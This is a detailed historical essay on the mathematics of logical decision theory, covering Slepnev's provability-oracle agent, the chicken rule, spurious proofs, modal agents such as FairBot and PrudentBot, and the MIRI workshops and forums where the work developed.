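Slepnev at first wrote that a second payoff would make S inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make S unsound. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and S proves A()≠1. S would be inconsistent only if it also proved A()=1, which would require proving that S has no proof of A()≠2. But if S is consistent, it can't prove that any statement is unprovable in S.

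Another reader thought the whole argument undermined itself, because anyone who proves A()=1 can also prove A()≠2, and a proof of A()≠2 sets off step 1. But the proof takes place outside S, so it doesn't set off step 1. If S is PA, people can reason about the agent in standard set theory, which is strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent could also use set theory as its own system, but then the people analyzing it would have to assume that set theory is sound. The agent's action is determined, and an outsider can work it out, but the agent's own system can't prove it.

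### What the oracle gained and cost

Slepnev's main claim for the new model was that it gave "optimal" a definite meaning. If S proves that an action is best, the agent takes it. For the earlier agent, this held only with a qualification about proof length, and Slepnev had no general way to separate "silly" conditionals from "serious" ones. With the oracle and the chicken rule, each action has at most one provable payoff, so there is no need to separate them.

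One reader asked why anyone needed such machinery when a program that always returns 1 also wins in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that the same agent works for many different world programs, and nobody has to tell it where its copies are. The agent still wins if someone scrambles the code of U() into another program that S can prove equivalent.

Nobody can run the agent. Slepnev accepted this because the aim at that stage was to define optimization mathematically, and building a good optimizer could wait. In an undated set of slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev puts the question as "What is the 'correct' decision, never mind the reasoning cost?" and describes programs with a fixed proof limit as "almost" equivalent to the ideal version. Real agents, then, are supposed to approximate the ideal. This is a reasonable way to start a theory, but ASP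 had already shown that extra computing power can make an agent of this kind do worse, so it is far from obvious that getting closer to the ideal is always an improvement.

The agent can also break down in step 2. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where it doesn't would roughly match the informal class of fair problems, but he had no strong argument that they did. It is easy to write a world that defeats the agent, and games between agents with different payoffs often defeat it.

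In January 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* raised a narrower objection. Step 3 works only if the agent can always tell which of two payoffs is larger. It can do this with whole numbers or fractions, but two real numbers may agree to as many digits as anyone has calculated, and the post argues that the algorithm fails for real-valued payoffs. The proposed replacement needs no oracle and gives the right answer if it has enough computing time, so it brings back the kind of limit Slepnev had wanted to remove.

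### The comment thread and the paper

In his post, Slepnev credited the basic idea to "Vladimir Nesov and me", and Nesov explained in the comments who had contributed what. Nesov had worked out the chicken rule in April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much nicer result there than it had for agents with limited proofs.

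Readers soon suggested alternatives. One proposed calling a conditional "P → Q" silly if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q outright. The same reader wondered whether a conditional might count as serious if its proof makes no use of the agent's code. A member of the mailing list replied that both ideas had already come up there, and added, "Good job figuring them out so quickly!" The first idea fails because someone can tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the verdict depends on accidental details of how the system lists its proofs. The second assumes that the world's code is already neatly divided into the agent and everything else. The list had also discussed a third suggestion, to let the agent act at random with a tiny probability. Readers were spending their effort on ideas that a few people had already rejected in private.

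In the thread, Slepnev was asked how the agent would fare against a program that cooperates only if S proves that both will make the same move. He gave an eight-step argument that the agent would break down, and asked readers to recheck it. One of them, Douglas, found a fatal mistake. The two then spent several exchanges working out when an agent would ever play chicken, but did not settle the original question.

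Several people thought the result deserved a wider audience. One wrote that it "totally deserves to be polished a bit and published in a mainstream journal". Another, who wanted Dai and Drescher as coauthors, reported that Nesov had said in an email of 4 January that the group could now write the material up. But members disagreed about what had to come first. One wanted to solve games in the oracle setting before writing anything. Another thought they had a good enough account of fair problems but none of ASP or asymmetric games, and that the paper could be about the line between the two. The group also discussed recasting agents as general propositions about actions, but this had produced no results so far.

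The joint paper seems never to have appeared. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's report for MIRI, *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), describes the model and still cites Slepnev's forum post for it. Nesov did write a fuller account of the problem, which was meant to take about a week and came out two and a half months late. The LessWrong page *ambient decision theory* lists it as *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*.

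Nobody involved was under much pressure to publish. Slepnev had become a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, on 1 December 2011, but the position was unpaid. Slepnev worked as a programmer at Google and didn't want to be a paid researcher "as long as I can support myself by programming". Google allowed the research, but not on company time (its 20% time was for Google projects). The institute hadn't asked for secrecy, and Slepnev hoped that the post would show a continuing preference for working in the open. A forum post took an evening or two and brought quick corrections, while a journal article would have taken far longer and done little for Slepnev's career in programming.

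### Agents written as formulas

An agent that nobody can run doesn't really have to be a program. Slepnev's slides contain a very small example in which both the agent and the world are sentences of arithmetic. Let A be true if the agent says "yes" to an offer of chocolate, and let U be true if it gets some. The offer is U ↔ A, and the agent is:

> A ↔ □(A → U)

In words, the agent says yes if and only if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. Since U is equivalent to A, PA proves A → U, so A and U are both true. If the offer is reversed, so that the agent gets chocolate for saying no, then U ↔ ¬A, and A → U is equivalent to ¬A. If PA proved ¬A, the agent would say yes, so PA would also prove A and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, A is false and the agent again gets chocolate.

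In February 2012 Nisan Stiennon carried out the same idea for the chicken-playing agent, with the proofs written out, in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012). The agent chooses between cooperating and defecting by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If PA proves that it cooperates, it defects.
2. If PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. If PA proves that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b, for some a greater than b, it cooperates.
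4. Otherwise it defects.

The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. Rule 1 applies exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, it can also prove that rule 1 applies and that the agent therefore defects, which is a contradiction. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that the agent cooperates. By a similar argument, rule 2 applies exactly when PA is consistent but becomes inconsistent once we add the axiom "PA is consistent".

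Stiennon then had the agent play a prisoner's dilemma against itself. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), the argument has three cases.

- If PA is inconsistent, both players follow rule 1 and defect.
- If PA is consistent but PA plus "PA is consistent" isn't, both follow rule 2 and cooperate.
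- If both systems are consistent, neither player uses rules 1 or 2. Suppose the first player cooperates. By rule 3, PA has proved that this pays more than defecting. Cooperating can only yield 2 or 0, and defecting 3 or 1, so the proved payoffs must be 2 and 1. That amounts to a proof that the players make the same move. The second player can use the same proof, so it cooperates too. The argument also runs the other way round.

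In every case the two moves match. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that the moves match, and therefore that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If both systems are consistent, rule 3 applies and both players cooperate.

Stiennon's original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev commented that a properly symmetric agent shouldn't need it, and Nisan later posted a version without it. Stiennon had also wanted to confirm that the agent still does well when the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. The agent isn't symmetric, because it defects by default, so swapping the labels in the proof doesn't work, and the claim remained a conjecture until Stiennon found a separate proof. Readers also made smaller corrections. One wrote "Your work is wrong" about a piece of shorthand, which Nesov thought an unfair description of "a minor technical inaccuracy". Another led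 Stiennon to withdraw a remark that part of the construction was computable.

The post ends with open questions, including how to handle more than two actions, real-number payoffs, uncertainty and asymmetric games, and whether the agent can be proved optimal. A 2015 tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, later connected the oracle agent to provability logic.

### Spurious proofs and a tournament

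In Slepnev's example of March 2012, an agent accepts a valid but misleading proof from a separate program, so the fault lies in the proof searcher. In the comments on his post, orthonormal asked whether the world could cause the same failure by itself. If an agent lists proofs by length and acts on the first one showing some action to be best, could someone write U() so that a particular spurious proof always comes first? Orthonormal also asked whether this could be done to an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev didn't know.

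A user called gRR tried to construct such a world. After several failed attempts, gRR described a U() that looks for a proof that the agent takes action 1, using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it finds one, it pays $5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else. Otherwise it pays $10 for action 2. gRR argued that, by Löb's theorem, the proof exists and the agent gets only $5. One step of the argument assumed that if action 1 is best, no other action can also be best. Slepnev gave a counterexample in which the agent takes action 2 and gets nothing. Then "action 1 would yield $1, and anything else less" is true, because the agent doesn't take action 1. "Action 2 yields nothing, and anything else no more" is also true. Nobody in the thread answered Slepnev's question.

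Patrick LaVictoire, posting as orthonormal, was trying to make the subject easier to get into. *Decision Theories* (orthonormal, 2012), an introduction for general readers, came out on 13 March and drew 174 comments, compared with 34 for Stiennon's formulas. A more technical series followed, set in a tournament where programmers submit programs that can read each other's code. LaVictoire's first contestant, a "naive" program, assumes each of its possible outputs in turn, tries to deduce the payoff, and picks the output with the highest payoff. If deduction fails, it falls back on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

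The naive program can find a spurious proof that leads it to take $1 instead of $10, as in the five-and-ten problem. In a tournament where the code is public beforehand, a rival can try to exploit this by writing a program that makes the useful proofs hard to find and the spurious ones easy. LaVictoire considered three quick repairs.

- Forbid the program to deduce its own output. This fails because the program can't recognize every disguised description of itself.
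- Trust that genuine proofs will be shorter and turn up first. Against this LaVictoire cited Slepnev's example and gRR's, treating the second as proved.
- Deduce only the opponent's move, and look up the payoff afterwards. This seemed safe in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it needs a payoff table from a trusted source, and the program might still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against its own copy.

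One reader called this approach naive and said that applied mathematicians would instead substitute each possible output into the equations and solve for the payoff, without analyzing their own program. LaVictoire agreed that substitution avoids spurious proofs, and said that CDT and TDT do roughly this. The two theories then differ largely in where in the world program they substitute the output. The chicken rule works without substitution, so it keeps Nesov's goal that the agent should find its copies by itself.

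### Objections to the chicken rule

In March 2013 a LessWrong user noticed that Slepnev's step 1 doesn't specify the order in which the agent checks its actions. A sound system never triggers the rule, so the order seems irrelevant. But suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma and differ only in that order. The first agent starts by checking whether S proves that it won't defect, and the second starts by checking whether S proves that it won't cooperate.

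If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both statements. The first agent would defect and get 3, and the second would cooperate and get 0. PA is consistent, but it can't prove that, so it can't prove anything that would be false if it were inconsistent. The first agent therefore can't prove any payoff for defecting except 3, and the second can't prove any payoff for cooperating except 0. If the first agent proved that defecting yields 3, it would defect, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Its proof would be sound only if the second agent cooperated, but the second agent won't cooperate for 0 when it can get at least 1 by defecting. So the first agent has no proof of any payoff for defecting, and it breaks down in step 2.

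Stiennon's proof avoids this only because both players follow the same rules in the same order, and so make the same move even in the two cases that never arise. Slepnev replied that the 2011 post had claimed cooperation only between identical agents. Another reader suggested going through the theorems of PA and taking the first action that any of them rules out, but the same problem then arises for agents that go through the theorems in different orders. The same reader proposed dropping the chicken rule and choosing the action with the highest provable lower bound on its payoff. This fails too. If PA proved that the agent returns an error, every bound for every action would be provable, so no bound would be the highest and the agent would return an error. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore does return an error. Nobody in the discussion found a fix. The objection doesn't affect the result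 for a single agent, but it is a serious problem for extending the method to games, because two agents that differ in such a trivial detail ought to be able to cooperate.

Other complaints concern the rule itself. Benson-Tilsen wrote that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose, and that it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural translation is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

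Benson-Tilsen's own theorem is nevertheless the best defence of the rule. It concerns agents with a provability oracle and no chicken rule. For each action, such an agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a known order and records the first one that PA can prove the action yields. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, PA can also prove that the action yields any payoff on the list, so the agent records the first. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and its list starts with $5 for taking the $5 and with $0 for taking the $10. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent records $5 and $0, and so takes the $5. It follows by Löb's theorem that the agent takes the $5.

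If both lists start with an infinite payoff, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make it record infinity for some action and take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take, which is impossible because PA is sound. So no such proof exists, and the agent records the true payoffs. This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this class, no other search order guarantees the best action in every such world, except that the highest possible payoff can replace infinity if there is one. An agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs may therefore have to keep itself partly ignorant. Benson-Tilsen took this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic instead.

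The rule remained hard for newcomers to learn about. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, written some years later, opens with its author's regret at having no explanation of the rule to recommend. In one of its cases, an agent pictures the number 5 or 10 just before choosing it and at no other time, so someone with its brain scans can show that it will choose 5. Such a demonstration is harmless to Slepnev's agent as long as it stays outside S, as the set-theoretic proof about Newcomb's problem does. If the scans became axioms of S, the agent would prove that it won't take the $10, and the chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so the axioms would be false however good the scanner was.

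## 2013 to 2014: research workshops and cooperation between modal agents

### From forum threads to week-long meetings

Stiennon worked alone on the cooperating formulas of February 2012 and posted them for readers to correct. The next result of this kind was a six-author paper, developed mostly at a three-week workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. MIRI had begun holding such workshops in November 2012, and its *Research Workshops* lists four people at the first: the Google engineers Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano (then a graduate student at Berkeley), and Yudkowsky. They spent eight days on another consequence of Löb's theorem. PA can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that trusts only PA has trouble justifying the construction of a successor that also acts on PA's proofs.

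Twelve people came to the April workshop and worked on three problems at once, including cooperation between programs. Five more workshops took place by May 2014, one in Oxford and the rest in Berkeley, each lasting seven to nine days. The list describes only one participant in these first seven workshops, Yudkowsky, as belonging to MIRI. The others had jobs or degrees elsewhere. Benja Fallenstein was a graduate student at Bristol and Stiennon at Stanford, while LaVictoire was a postdoctoral mathematician at Wisconsin and later worked for the company Quixey. Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, who had all written to the private mailing list, attended the September 2013 workshop on decision theory. All nine participants in the May 2014 workshop had been to earlier ones.

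The workshops were part of MIRI's turn from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, one MIRI speaker explains the change. The speaker thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it.

### From Masquerade to PrudentBot

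MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) is a history of the April result that draws on conversations with many of the contributors. It goes back to LaVictoire's tournament series of 2012. By the end of that series, LaVictoire had a program, later named Masquerade, that seemed to formalize something like TDT. Other researchers in the field hardly reacted. In July 2012, while in the San Francisco Bay Area for an unrelated workshop, LaVictoire tracked down Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Christiano to explain the idea in person, and they were encouraging. In August Slepnev, also visiting, pointed out that Löb's theorem broke the program. LaVictoire repaired it in September by making it work through successively stronger formal systems. Slepnev also insisted that the work needed a result about optimality, so LaVictoire proposed a definition of optimality, but noticed in October that Masquerade didn't satisfy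 it.

LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade early in the April workshop. The participants' attempts to adjust it led to a general class of programs, which they called modal agents. Barasz and Herreshoff then wrote software that calculates how any two modal agents play against each other, and near the end of the workshop Christiano came up with PrudentBot, the paper's main agent. LaVictoire wrote in the June 2013 LessWrong announcement, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that the group found nothing better than Masquerade until it had this software. The software may be the most useful thing the workshop added to the forum, because readers had needed several exchanges to find the mistake in a Löbian argument, and now anyone could test a new agent by running it.

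### Provability logic and the chain of worlds

The software is possible because modal agents are formulas of GL, the modal logic of provability. GL contains all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and two further axiom schemes:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules of inference: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The second axiom scheme is Löb's theorem written as a formula. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence made by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic, so a short calculation in GL can replace a long one in arithmetic.

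A formula is *fully modalized* if every letter in it is inside a box, so □p → □□q is fully modalized but p ∧ □q isn't. The self-referential equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every sentence is a solution of p ↔ p. But if every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, the *modal fixed-point theorem* guarantees a solution that doesn't contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, p ↔ □p describes a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. The solution is ⊤, a trivial truth, so the program finds a proof and returns 1. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so a sentence that states its own unprovability is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

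In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the theorem to define matches between agents that refer to each other. Earlier researchers had looked for fixed points of strategies that react directly to each other's moves, and often found several or none. Modal agents react only to what can be proved about each other's moves, so every match has exactly one outcome.

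One can find the outcome using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □A is true at a world if and only if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥, and world 0 corresponds to the case where PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "PA is consistent". Stiennon's proof had treated these two cases and then all the higher ones.

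The value of a fully modalized formula at any world depends only on the worlds below it, so we can compute the values from the bottom up without searching for proofs. At higher worlds, a boxed statement may change from true to false, but never back. Once two neighbouring worlds agree on all the boxed statements in a match, every higher world agrees too, so a match with k boxed statements settles by world k. The settled values are the real outcome because PA and all the systems made by repeatedly adding consistency axioms are consistent.

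### Four agents

Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". Four of the paper's agents, with their abbreviations, are:

- **CooperateBot:** CB(Y) ↔ ⊤
- **DefectBot:** DB(Y) ↔ ⊥
- **FairBot:** FB(Y) ↔ □Y(FB)
- **PrudentBot:** PB(Y) ↔ □Y(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Y(DB))

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and this second proof may assume that PA is consistent (¬□⊥). Adding that assumption to PA as an axiom gives PA+1, adding the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on.

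A modal agent chooses its move using a fully modalized formula about how the opponent plays against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot's list is empty, and PrudentBot's contains only DefectBot.

The aim was to improve on CliqueBot, the paper's name for a program that game theorists had known since the 1980s. CliqueBot cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, but if two people write it slightly differently, their programs defect against each other. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because a modal agent's move depends only on how the opponent behaves, not on how the opponent's code is written.

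FairBot can't be exploited either if PA is sound, since it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does. It also cooperates with other versions of itself. Suppose two different people each write a FairBot. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' code.
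2. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
3. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both programs cooperate.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA can't prove that a search for a proof will fail. The two programs can also cooperate without using the same formal system. One that searches for proofs in PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

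LaVictoire credits FairBot to Slepnev's 2010 LessWrong post. The program in that post looked for a proof that both players would make the same move. Readers showed in the comments on the announcement that an agent defined by this test always makes the same moves as FairBot, although the two tests seem different.

Like Slepnev's program, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though defecting would give it a better outcome. Barasz and colleagues defend calling this a fault, though doing so may seem churlish. They give the example of someone with a cold who would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could have mutated and put the patient in hospital, but it didn't, so it has technically "cooperated" in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. Much of the world behaves the same way whatever an agent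 decides, and the agent shouldn't make concessions to all of it.

### PrudentBot against FairBot

The formulas for this match are:

- FB(DB) ↔ □⊥, since DefectBot never cooperates
- FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)
- PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB))

Call the last boxed statement the DefectBot test. From the bottom of the chain upwards, the values are:

| World | FB(DB) | FB(PB) | DefectBot test | PB(FB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
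| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. At world 1 a boxed statement is true if the statement inside the box holds at world 0. DefectBot's cooperation is ⊥, which is false at world 0, so FairBot now defects against DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperated with each other at world 0, so at world 1 FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot and the first half of PrudentBot's formula is true. The second half, the DefectBot test, requires "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" to hold at world 0. It does, because PA is inconsistent there, which makes the condition false. At world 2 we must also check world 1, where PA is consistent and FairBot does defect against DefectBot, so the test is still true. Worlds 1 and 2 agree on every boxed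 statement, so the result no longer changes and both agents cooperate.

Without the assumption that PA is consistent, the test would be □¬FB(DB), which fails from world 1 onwards because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against itself.

Against CooperateBot, the first half of PrudentBot's formula is always true. CooperateBot never defects, so the second half becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 onwards. PrudentBot therefore defects.

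The same method gives the results of the other matches. Each cell gives the row agent's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If each of the four agents plays the other three and a copy of itself, the payoffs used earlier give CooperateBot a total of 4, DefectBot 6, FairBot 7 and PrudentBot 8.

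PrudentBot's action has to depend on how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose that a modal agent X's action depends only on how its opponent treats X, and that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since each provably cooperates with X, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

Two PrudentBots can still fail to cooperate if they rely on different formal systems. A reader of the announcement asked about this and learned that each one's DefectBot test must use a system that proves the consistency of the system in which the other looks for cooperation. The standard version, which uses PA and PA+1, therefore fails to cooperate with a version that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The advice in the thread was to look for cooperation in PA and run the test in a much stronger system, such as PA+100.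 Using the stronger system has no simple drawback.

### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does everything its designers wanted, but they couldn't show that it was the best modal agent, or say what "best" should mean. No agent does at least as well as every other agent against every opponent, because an opponent can punish one particular program. This is true even among modal agents. If two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For instance, TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

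Modal agents also fall short of a weaker standard, which asks only that an agent make the right move in each match and ignores any punishment for its moves elsewhere. The paper describes a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot defects against everybody at worlds 0 to K, and above that it cooperates if PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out the proof because it was too long for a minor result, but the chain of worlds shows why the claim is true. WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so an agent that has settled on defecting against DefectBot by then will also defect against WaitFairBot at world K. PA+K therefore can't prove that the agent cooperates, so WaitFairBot never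 cooperates with it.

JustBot causes a different problem. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. An ideal agent would cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which would still cooperate because the agent cooperates with FairBot. But JustBot and FairBot behave identically towards every opponent, so no modal agent can treat them differently.

A commenter on the announcement found another obstacle in UnfairBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. PA can prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot only if the agent cooperates at world 0, and that it defects against UnfairBot only if it defects there, so PA can't prove both. More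 generally, the only move that PA can prove a modal agent will make is the one it would make if PA were inconsistent.

None of this rules out a weaker definition of optimality, and the paper lists the question as open. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is good enough in practice, since nobody should expect to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot or JustBot. This is plausible but is a guess about which opponents are common. Another commenter described an agent that simulates its opponent playing against a slightly simpler version of the agent, then copies the opponent's move. The simplest version is CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next version defects against PrudentBot, and so does every version after that. An agent that cooperated with every version, including CooperateBot, would do better against these imitators. Someone replied that CooperateBots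 are likely to be far more common than imitators, which is again an assumption about the population.

The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, which they do not solve. In 2010, Slepnev had already expected trouble with bargaining.

### Publication and early objections

The draft went up on LessWrong in June 2013. When a reader remarked that MIRI was producing papers quickly, someone replied that these were write-ups of research done over a long period. At the September workshop, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that the WaitFairBot result was harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought. In December, Fallenstein noticed that the draft didn't properly show that a match depends only on the two agents' formulas, and supplied the missing arguments. LaVictoire put the revised paper on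 the preprint server arXiv in January 2014.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote a shorter version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, for a workshop at AAAI-14, a large academic conference on artificial intelligence. It starts from the fact that agents usually know something about each other before they play, and treats access to source code as the limiting case. It adds that more realistic agents would have probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms, and that the results may extend to such agents to the extent that deduction still matters to them. It keeps FairBot, PrudentBot and the virus, but drops the general theory of modal agents and the section on optimality. The cuts make sense for computer scientists, who could be interested in cooperation between programs without caring about UDT, but they also removed the question Slepnev had thought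 most important, whether any of these agents is optimal.

According to both versions, the theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The theorems assume that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the computations may be intractably long. Barasz and colleagues thought that governments and corporations might resemble their agents more closely than people do, though they didn't think applying the results to them would be straightforward. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch (2022) applied agents of this type to institutions whose procedures are fully visible.

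LessWrong readers soon raised the problem of computing time. The site was holding its own competition that month, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, and a commenter on the announcement said that an entry that searched for proofs would always run out of time before finding the Löbian ones. The commenter suggested that a program could first check whether its opponent was a modal agent written in a standard form and, if so, calculate the result on the chain of worlds. Another reader thought that agents should publish proofs about themselves, because an agent that wants others to trust it has good reason to do the work once and share the result.

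A more basic objection was that strangers rarely have reliable access to each other's source code. One reader pointed out that real-world cooperation mostly depends on kinship, repeated dealings and reputation. The reply was that this is true of animals but needn't be true of software, which can easily show its code and may benefit from doing so, because people are more likely to run a program that can prove what it will do. The reader answered that people who run unfamiliar software today rely mainly on reputation and on isolating the program, and that the program's author could hide malicious behaviour in the hardware or the compiler. The other side had to assume that the person checking the code controls the hardware and the compiler. That is reasonable if the program runs on the checker's own machine, but much less so if two programs on separate machines only exchange messages.

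The last objection concerned evolution. Suppose a population consists of FairBots, and successful programs make more copies of themselves. A CooperateBot that appears by mutation scores 2 in every match, just as the FairBots do, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. A DefectBot scores 3 against CooperateBots and 1 against FairBots, so DefectBots start to do better than FairBots once CooperateBots make up more than half the population. The critic expected the whole population to end up defecting. CliqueBots don't have this problem, because they defect against any mutant. The critic argued that PrudentBots are little better than FairBots, since they can drift into being FairBots and fail to punish most exploitable programs.

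Another commenter had suggested studying a repeated tournament in this way, and noted that PrudentBots do better than FairBots if the population contains CooperateBots. This partly answers the objection. CooperateBots lose to PrudentBots, so they can't spread while PrudentBots are common. If new CooperateBots keep appearing, PrudentBots also have a steady advantage over FairBots, which makes the first step of the drift less likely. But a program that defects against the exact code of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else passes PrudentBot's test and scores as well as PrudentBot, so it can spread by chance. A DefectBot with one line of its code rewritten can then exploit it.

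## Late 2014 to 2015: a separate forum and modal UDT

### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

The workshops produced results faster than anyone published them. In November 2014 MIRI opened a forum for this research, later called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). In *Welcome!* (2014), Fallenstein explains that LessWrong had hosted some of the discussions, but that technical work on safe AI had never been entirely on topic there. Fallenstein also wanted to publish more quickly. MIRI had a backlog of results that were fairly easy to write up, but it was hard to explain to outsiders why they mattered. Readers who already knew the background wouldn't need that explanation.

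Anyone could read the forum, but only invited members could post or comment. The first members were a few veterans of the private mailing list that the forum replaced. Fallenstein thanked Slepnev for the initial push to create it. The forum gave the subject its own space, as a LessWrong commenter had suggested in 2011, and made new results public.

The AI Alignment Forum superseded IAFF in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, and some copies of these posts now online have the wrong date. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the first post to write UDT in provability logic, is dated 24 August 2017, but its comments are from 2014. One of Fallenstein's posts is dated 10 January 2015 in the links under *A primer on provability logic*, but a sequel from 15 November 2014 says it came out "yesterday".

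### Opening to newcomers

MIRI publicised the forum on 18 March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists eight posts from the first few months, half of them about decision theory. Newcomers could now contribute, under rules modelled partly on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Anyone with a Facebook account could submit a link to work published elsewhere. Members could reply to the link after one member liked it, and the public could see it after two likes. People who submitted good original work could become full members.

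LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) lists the forum's topics, from decision theory to designing AI systems that don't resist correction. Two days after MIRI's notice, LaVictoire announced the forum on LessWrong in *New forum for MIRI research*. The post's reason for moving was that academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

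Many replies were about what the forum excluded. The first version of the rules banned "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". A reader warned that this could encourage "cargo cult formalization" and discourage attempts to make vague ideas precise. LaVictoire changed the wording to "non-technical philosophizing". The rules also excluded recent advances in AI and machine learning, and one reader left in disgust at this "anti-rationalist ivory tower".

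That reader pointed out that recommendation engines were already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Building a simple engine that respected its makers' values, the reader argued, would help people immediately and teach theorists more than a problem chosen without regard to practice. Real AI systems would probably combine many special-purpose techniques, so proofs about agents with unlimited computing power might not apply to them. The reader also expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years and doubted that MIRI would have practical results by then.

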